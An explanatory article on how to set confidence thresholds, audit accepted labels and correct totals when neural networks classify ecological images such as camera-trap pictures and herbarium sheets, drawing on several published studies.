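Snapshot Serengeti has 225 motion-triggered cameras in a Tanzanian national park and tens of thousands of volunteers who label the pictures. In *Automatically identifying, counting, and describing wild animals in camera-trap images*, Norouzzadeh, Nguyen and colleagues (2017) trained networks on the project's 3.2 million pictures. One network separated empty pictures from those with animals, and the averaged outputs of nine networks were used to choose among 48 species.

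On 3,800 bursts of pictures that experts had labelled, the nine networks named the right species 94.9% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the volunteers. To match the volunteers, the researchers accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.43, and 97.2% of the animal pictures passed. The table applies their percentages to 10,000 animal pictures.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors among them | Left for people | Errors among those |
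|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 510 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.43 | 9,720 | 330 | 280 | 180 |
| 0.99 | 6,610 | 13 | 3,390 | 497 |

At the lower threshold, almost two thirds of the pictures left for people have a wrong answer, so people spend little time checking correct ones. However, 330 errors remain. The higher threshold removes nearly all of them but requires 12 times as much checking.

For the whole collection, Norouzzadeh and colleagues estimate a saving of more than 17,000 hours of human work. Three quarters of the pictures are empty, so most of this saving comes from the network that removes empty pictures. That part of the estimate is less certain because the experts had not labelled any empty pictures. The researchers assumed that volunteers were 96.6% accurate on those too, and they measured the network's accuracy (96.8%) against the volunteers' labels.

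The result also applies only to known cameras. The researchers kept each burst entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, but the same cameras supplied both. Beery and colleagues found that the error rate roughly doubled at new cameras. If the errors among accepted answers doubled too, the 0.43 threshold would let through about 660 errors instead of 330. The share of pictures that pass might hardly change, in which case the project's staff would have no sign that anything was wrong. Some networks stay well calibrated at new sites, but checking this requires labels from those sites.

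Overall accuracy also hides low accuracy on some rare animals, which was close to zero for some of the rarest species. Wildebeest, zebra and Thomson's gazelle make up 63% of the bursts with animals. There are more than 100,000 bursts of wildebeest but only 17 of the zorilla, a small striped relative of the weasel. Showing the network rare species more often during training raised its accuracy on rhinoceroses from near zero to about 80%, but did not help every rare species.

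### Separate thresholds for each species

A confidence of 0.95 can be safe to accept for an easily recognised species but not for one with many lookalikes. In *A new method to control error rates in automated species identification*, Villon, Mouillot and colleagues (2020) therefore set a separate threshold for each of 20 reef fishes around Mayotte, in the Indian Ocean. They trained a network on 69,169 images, chose the thresholds on 6,320 others and tested them on another 13,232. The images in the last two sets came from videos shot on different days and at different sites from the training videos, which makes this a harder test than the one on the Serengeti pictures.

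Without thresholds, the network misclassified 22% of the images, averaged over species. The strictest thresholds reduced this to 2.98% but marked roughly 30% of the images "unsure". A looser setting, which kept as many correct answers as possible, left about 12% misclassified and about 11% marked "unsure".

The 2.98% is a share of all images, including those that people still have to label. Among the accepted answers, about 4% were wrong. The error rate was much higher for some species. For the wrasse *Gomphosus caeruleus*, a quarter of the accepted answers were wrong even under the strictest setting.

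Part of the difficulty is that each threshold was chosen using few images. Some species had as few as 41 images in the set used for choosing thresholds, and because the researchers took five frames per second from each video, those images may show only a handful of fish. When the researchers swapped the two sets, the share of unsure answers under the strictest setting rose by about nine percentage points.

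It is also unclear how much the separate thresholds contributed. Under the strictest setting, all 20 were between 0.9986 and 0.9998, so a single very high threshold for all species might have worked nearly as well. But small differences can matter when most confidences are that close to 1.

### Discarding doubtful images can bias the results

Some projects have so many images that they discard the doubtful ones instead of having people label them. Bateux, Koss and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the accuracy of automated labeling of specimen images datasets*, did this with photographs of dried plants from herbaria. They trained separate yes-or-no networks for buds, flowers, fruit and the absence of all three. They used 47,551 sheets labelled by experts and held back a fifth of them for testing.

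| Minimum confidence | Flowers: accuracy | Flowers: rejected | Fruit: accuracy | Fruit: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 86.3% | 0% | 82.4% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 91.8% | 19% | 88.9% | 23% |
| 0.90 | 95.1% | 37% | 93.6% | 43% |
| 0.99 | 98.6% | 70% | 98.0% | 77% |

The study's abstract claims over 99% accuracy with about 65% of the labels rejected. The detailed results are slightly worse, with 98.6% accuracy for flowers after rejecting 70%.

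Bateux and colleagues then repeated an earlier study, based on about 15,000 sheets labelled by people, which had found that invasive plants in New England fruit 26 days later than native ones. When they accepted every answer from the network, the difference was 9 days. With a confidence threshold of 0.99, it was 25 days, although this left too few sheets to estimate a date for three species. The agreement is encouraging because the researchers chose the threshold to roughly match the accuracy of human labellers, not to reproduce the earlier result.

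The images a network classifies confidently can be unrepresentative. The network tended to be confident about sheets with large, obvious flowers and unsure about small or ambiguous structures. If a fruit network recognises only ripe fruit with confidence, the average fruiting date will be too late even if every accepted label is correct. Raising the confidence threshold makes this bias worse. Bateux and colleagues warn about the bias and suggest that people label sheets from the species with the most rejections.

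In other studies, the final estimate depends on the balance between missed animals and false detections. Anschau, Denman and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Thresholds*, estimated the number of wallabies and pademelons, two small relatives of the kangaroo, around 33 cameras on King Island in Tasmania. Their statistical model required only a record of whether each camera had detected at least one of these animals in each of seven weeks. Three people took about two weeks to check the detections by hand, and the checked detections gave an estimate of 142 animals. The researchers then repeated the calculation with unchecked detections at four confidence thresholds.

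| Threshold | Camera-weeks with animals missed | Camera-weeks with false detections | Estimated animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 15 | 241 |
| 0.50 | 18 | 8 | 181 |
| 0.75 | 24 | 4 | 148 |
| 0.80 | 27 | 3 | 117 |

The setting with the fewest total errors gave the worst estimate. Anschau and colleagues infer that recognising empty weeks matters more for this model's estimates than finding every animal. A threshold of 0.75 gave an estimate within six animals of the manual result. Raising it to 0.80 lowered the estimate by 31 animals, even though the two error counts changed by only four camera-weeks. An ecologist elsewhere could not know that 0.75 was the right choice without doing a manual check first.

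All four estimates fall inside the manual estimate's 95% interval of 63 to 254, so for a single survey the choice of threshold may matter less than the small number of cameras. The threshold could matter more when comparing years, because a change in the classifier's errors could look like a change in the population. People checking images by hand can also save time by stopping at the first confirmed detection in each camera-week, since one animal is enough.

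### A random audit of the accepted answers

Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 images. 8,000 pass the confidence threshold, and people plan to check the other 2,000. The average confidence of the 8,000 is 0.97, which implies that 3% of their labels, or 240, are wrong.

Before accepting the 8,000 images, the project draws 200 of them at random and has people label them. They find 18 errors (9%), with a 95% interval of about 6% to 14%. The best estimate for all 8,000 is therefore 720 errors, with a plausible range of about 460 to 1,100. The classifier is clearly overconfident on these images, because if the true error rate were 3%, an audit of this size would find 18 or more errors less than once in 10,000 tries.

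Reviewing the other 2,000 images would find none of the 720 errors. Even if reviewers corrected every mistake they saw, about 7% of the labels in the finished collection would be wrong, compared with the 2.4% the project expected. The audit takes a tenth as much work as the review, but it fixes only the 18 errors it finds. It is mainly useful for showing that the threshold is unsafe.

The project can then raise the threshold, fit a new temperature on the audited images or correct its final totals for the errors. To choose a new threshold, it needs to know how the error rate varies with confidence. Suppose 6,000 of the accepted images have a confidence above 0.99 and an error rate of 4%, and the other 2,000 have an error rate of 24%. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would send those 2,000 to people as well. Undetected errors would fall from 720 to 240, but people would have to check twice as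 many images.

### How many images to check

If an audit finds no errors, the error rate is probably low but need not be zero. With an error rate of $e$, the probability of finding no errors in $n$ random checks is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $e$ gives an upper limit of about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. The error rate is therefore below about 1% if 300 checks find no errors, but only below about 10% if 30 checks find none.

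When an audit does find errors, the margin around the measured accuracy $A$ is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

With an accuracy of 90%, 400 checks give a margin of about 3 percentage points. The table shows how many checks other margins need.

| Expected accuracy | Within 3 points | Within 2 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 385 | about 865 | about 3,460 |
| 95% | about 205 | about 460 | about 1,825 |

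Halving the margin of error takes four times as many checks. The size of the collection hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so a random sample of 400 is about as informative for a million images as for 10,000.

These numbers assume that the images are independent. Pictures from one burst are not, because a classifier that misnames an animal in one picture will probably misname it in the next. If bursts have $m$ pictures each and the errors within a burst have a correlation of $\rho$, the sample is worth only

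$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent pictures. For 400 pictures from 40 bursts of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, this is about 73. It is better to draw 400 bursts and check one picture from each. Bursts from the same camera can also share errors, as in Fergus's test, so the sample should cover many cameras.

### Sampling by site, species and confidence

A simple random sample consists mostly of images of common species from busy sites. Suppose 40 of the 8,000 accepted images carry the label of a rare species. A random sample of 200 will contain one of them on average, and there is a 37% chance that it contains none. The estimated overall error rate could be 2% even if all 40 labels were wrong. Because there are only 40 of these images, people can check them all.

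For larger groups, the project can divide the images by site, species or confidence and draw a separate random sample from each group. The overall error rate is then a weighted average,

$$\hat{e} = \sum_g W_g\,\hat{e}_g$$

where $W_g$ is the group's share of all the accepted images and $\hat{e}_g$ is the error rate in its sample. Suppose people check 100 of the 6,000 images above 0.99 and find 4 errors, then check 100 of the other 2,000 and find 24. The overall rate is 0.75 × 4% plus 0.25 × 24%, or 9%. Adding up the errors without weights would give 14%, because the sample contains too many of the less confident images.

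Grouping images by every combination of site, species and confidence would take too many checks. With 20 sites, 10 species and two confidence levels, even 30 images per combination adds up to 12,000 images. A project that mainly worries about new locations should group by site, and one that has to report on a protected species should group by species.

Checking the images labelled as a rare species shows how many of those labels are wrong, but not how many animals of that species the classifier missed. The missed animals are labelled as other species, and a random sample of those images will hardly ever include them. A more practical way to find them is to search the images in which the classifier ranks the rare species second to fifth. In the Serengeti test, the right species was among the networks' five most probable answers 99.1% of the time, but that figure mostly reflects common species,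 so the search may miss a larger share of the rare ones. The errors it finds also can't be included in the overall error rate, because the images aren't a random sample.

### Using a small labelled sample to correct a total

Many users want a total or a percentage more than they want a correct label for every image. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the classifier's answers on all images with human labels on a random sample. To estimate the share of images that show deer, let $f_i$ be 1 if the classifier's answer for image $i$ is "deer" and 0 otherwise, and let $y_i$ be the human label in the same form. With $N$ images in the collection and $n$ in the labelled sample, the estimate is

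$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} (y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the classifier's estimate, and the second corrects its average error. Suppose the classifier labels 30% of 10,000 images "deer". In a random sample of 400, it wrongly labels 28 images "deer" and misses 8 deer. The correction is (8 − 28)/400, or −5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 25%.

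The 95% margin is about 2.9 points. With the human labels alone it would be 4.2 points, and people would have to label about 860 images to bring it down to 2.9. The method saves more labels when the classifier is more accurate. A poor classifier widens the interval, but the interval is still valid, even if the classifier is poorly calibrated.

The correction assumes that the labelled images are a random sample of the collection it is applied to. If the 400 images come from last year's cameras, the correction of −5 points reflects the classifier's errors on those cameras' images. At a new site where the classifier misses more deer than it falsely reports, the correction would be in the wrong direction.

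In *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data*, Cohen, Schliep and colleagues (2026) combine human and machine labels through a fuller statistical model. They studied the body condition of white-tailed deer in North Carolina, scored from 1 (very thin) to 5 (plump). A network trained on 2,869 human scores scored 104,464 images in about 40 minutes, work that would have taken people more than five months. The images used in the analysis had only 92 human scores.

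The model assumes that each deer has one true score, which nobody observes directly. It treats a person's score as an imperfect reading of this true score, with errors that vary from person to person, and the network's five confidences as another imperfect reading, which can be noisier for poor images. It estimates these errors together with the effects of habitat and season, so it does not need to assume that confidences are calibrated probabilities. It also has no confidence threshold below which images are discarded. Cohen and colleagues point out that discarding low-confidence images biases the result if, for example, thin deer are harder to score.

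Using the model, the researchers found better body condition in males during the mating season, as they expected, and in green, open habitat. They showed on simulated data that the model improved predictive power. For the real deer, they had 92 human scores, an average of about 18 for each of the five levels, which is little direct evidence of how the network's confidences relate to the true scores. The analysis has to rely on the model's assumptions for the rest, whereas prediction-powered inference relies mainly on the sample being chosen at random.

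### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal labelling uses a random sample to decide which of the classifier's answers to accept. In *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), the user sets $\alpha$, the largest acceptable share of wrong labels. A slightly stricter version of the procedure, which leaves out a random term, has four steps.

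1. People label a random sample of $n$ images. Let $n_0$ be the number that the classifier got wrong.
2. For each of the $m$ other images, count the wrong answers in the sample that have at least as high a confidence. Call this number $k$ and calculate $p = (k+1)/(n_0+1)$. A small $p$ means that the classifier is more confident about this image than about nearly all of its known mistakes.
3. Sort the $m$ images from the smallest $p$ to the largest.
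4. Find the largest $j$ for which the $j$-th value of $p$ is at most $\alpha j(n+1)/\bigl(m(n_0+1)\bigr)$, and accept the first $j$ answers.

The number $n_0$ cancels out, and the condition becomes

$$\frac{m}{n+1}\,(k+1) \le \alpha j$$

The left side estimates the number of wrong answers among the $j$ accepted ones, and the right side is the number the user allows. With 499 labelled images and 10,000 others, each mistake in the sample stands for about 20 in the collection. Suppose the user allows 5% errors and a threshold accepts 8,000 answers, so 400 may be wrong. If the sample has 36 mistakes above that threshold, the estimate is (36 + 1) × 20 = 740, so the threshold is too low. A higher threshold that accepts 5,000 answers allows 250 errors, and it passes if the sample has at most 11 mistakes above it.

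Huang and colleagues prove that the share of wrong labels among the accepted ones is at most $\alpha$ on average, for any classifier and a sample of any size. The guarantee holds even if the confidences are poorly calibrated, because the method uses only their order. If confidence does a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones, the method accepts fewer images.

The guarantee holds on average over many repetitions, so the error rate in one collection can be above 5%. It also applies to all accepted labels together. If 2% of them name a rare species, every one of those could be wrong and the overall error rate could still be within the 5% limit.

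The proof requires the labelled sample and the other images to come from the same distribution, which a random sample from the collection ensures. Huang and colleagues report that the method also held up in a test with distribution shift, but the proof does not cover that case. Suppose the project reuses a sample from its old sites, which has 15 mistakes above the threshold that accepts 8,000 answers. The estimate is 16 × 20 = 320 errors, below the 400 allowed. If 9% of the accepted answers at the new site are wrong, the project has accepted 720 errors, although the method was supposed to keep the average to at most 400. The project can't rule this out with unlabelled images alone.

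### When the people who check make mistakes

All these calculations treat the human label as correct. In *Economical crowdsourcing for camera trap image classification*, Hsing, Bradley and colleagues compared volunteers' answers on MammalWeb with the researchers' own labels for 10,478 bursts. When a single volunteer named a species, it was in the pictures about 95% of the time, but 20.6% of "nothing" answers were wrong.

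The volunteers correctly answered "nothing" for 97.7% of the empty bursts, but they overlooked many animals, especially small ones.

| Animal in the burst | Volunteers who named it | Volunteers who answered "nothing" |
|---|---|---|
| Badger | 95.5% | 3.5% |
| Roe deer | 93.1% | 5.3% |
| Rabbit | 87.1% | 6.2% |
| Hedgehog | 79.0% | 13.6% |
| Small rodent | 61.5% | 36.9% |

If a classifier wrongly removes 100 bursts with small rodents as empty and one volunteer audits them, the volunteer will overlook about 37. Such misses also cast doubt on the Serengeti figures for empty pictures, since both the assumed human accuracy and the test labels depend on volunteers noticing the animals. The Serengeti project collected more answers for each burst, which should have reduced the problem.

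Repeated answers help much more for some animals than for others. Confidence reaches 97.5% once two volunteers agree on a badger, but stays below that even when ten agree on "nothing". Hsing and colleagues calculate that a burst needs an average of 9.2 answers to reach 97.5% confidence and 14.1 to reach 99%, while the project was receiving about 3.6.

Mistakes by checkers can make an audit's result too high or too low. If the true error rate is $e$, and a checker notices a share $d$ of the wrong answers and disputes a share $a$ of the right ones, the audit will report

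$$e\,d + (1-e)\,a$$

If a checker notices 90% of the wrong answers and disputes 5% of the right ones, a true error rate of 9% looks like 12.7%, and a true rate of 1% looks like 5.9%. An audit by this checker can therefore show that a classifier is bad, but not that it is very good.

An expert should therefore look at every image on which the checker and the classifier disagree. The expert should also see a random sample of those on which they agree, because both can make the same mistake. MammalWeb volunteers often mistook brown hares for rabbits, which are more common in the area, and a classifier trained on their labels could learn to do the same.

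Checkers should label the image before they see the classifier's answer. Norouzzadeh and colleagues suggest showing volunteers the most probable species to save time, but they note that people might then accept wrong suggestions. That may be a reasonable risk in a review, but in an audit, accepting wrong suggestions would hide the errors that the audit is meant to count.

### When to audit again

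An audit's result applies to the images the audit was drawn from, and it can go out of date. The table lists events that should prompt a new audit. "Evidence" means an experiment or calculation has shown that such a change can make the old error rate wrong, and "judgement" means the advice is only a sensible precaution.

| Event | Reason for a new audit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New cameras, a new hospital or a new scanner | Beery and colleagues found many more errors at new cameras | Evidence |
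| A new version of the classifier | Two versions of DeepFaune-UK mistook roe deer for fallow deer at very different rates | Evidence |
| A large change in how common the classes are | Positive calls are wrong more often when the class becomes rarer | Evidence |
| A new species or disease that is not on the classifier's list | Classifiers can be confident about images of unseen classes | Evidence |
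| A new season at the same site | The mix of species changed greatly from month to month at some cameras | Evidence for the change, judgement about when to audit |
| A sudden change in average confidence or in the share of images below the threshold | The images may have changed, though steady confidence does not prove that they haven't | Judgement |
| New labelling rules or new checkers | People differ in what they notice and where they draw the line between classes | Judgement |
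| A fixed interval, such as every three months | Some changes have no visible sign | Judgement |

Routine audits can be small. Suppose a project's last full audit found an error rate of 3%, and it now checks 100 accepted images every three months and runs a full audit whenever 7 or more are wrong. If the rate is still 3%, a round of checks will trigger an unnecessary full audit about 3% of the time. If the rate has risen to 9%, a round will trigger a full audit about 81% of the time, and two rounds in a row will both miss the increase only about 4% of the time.
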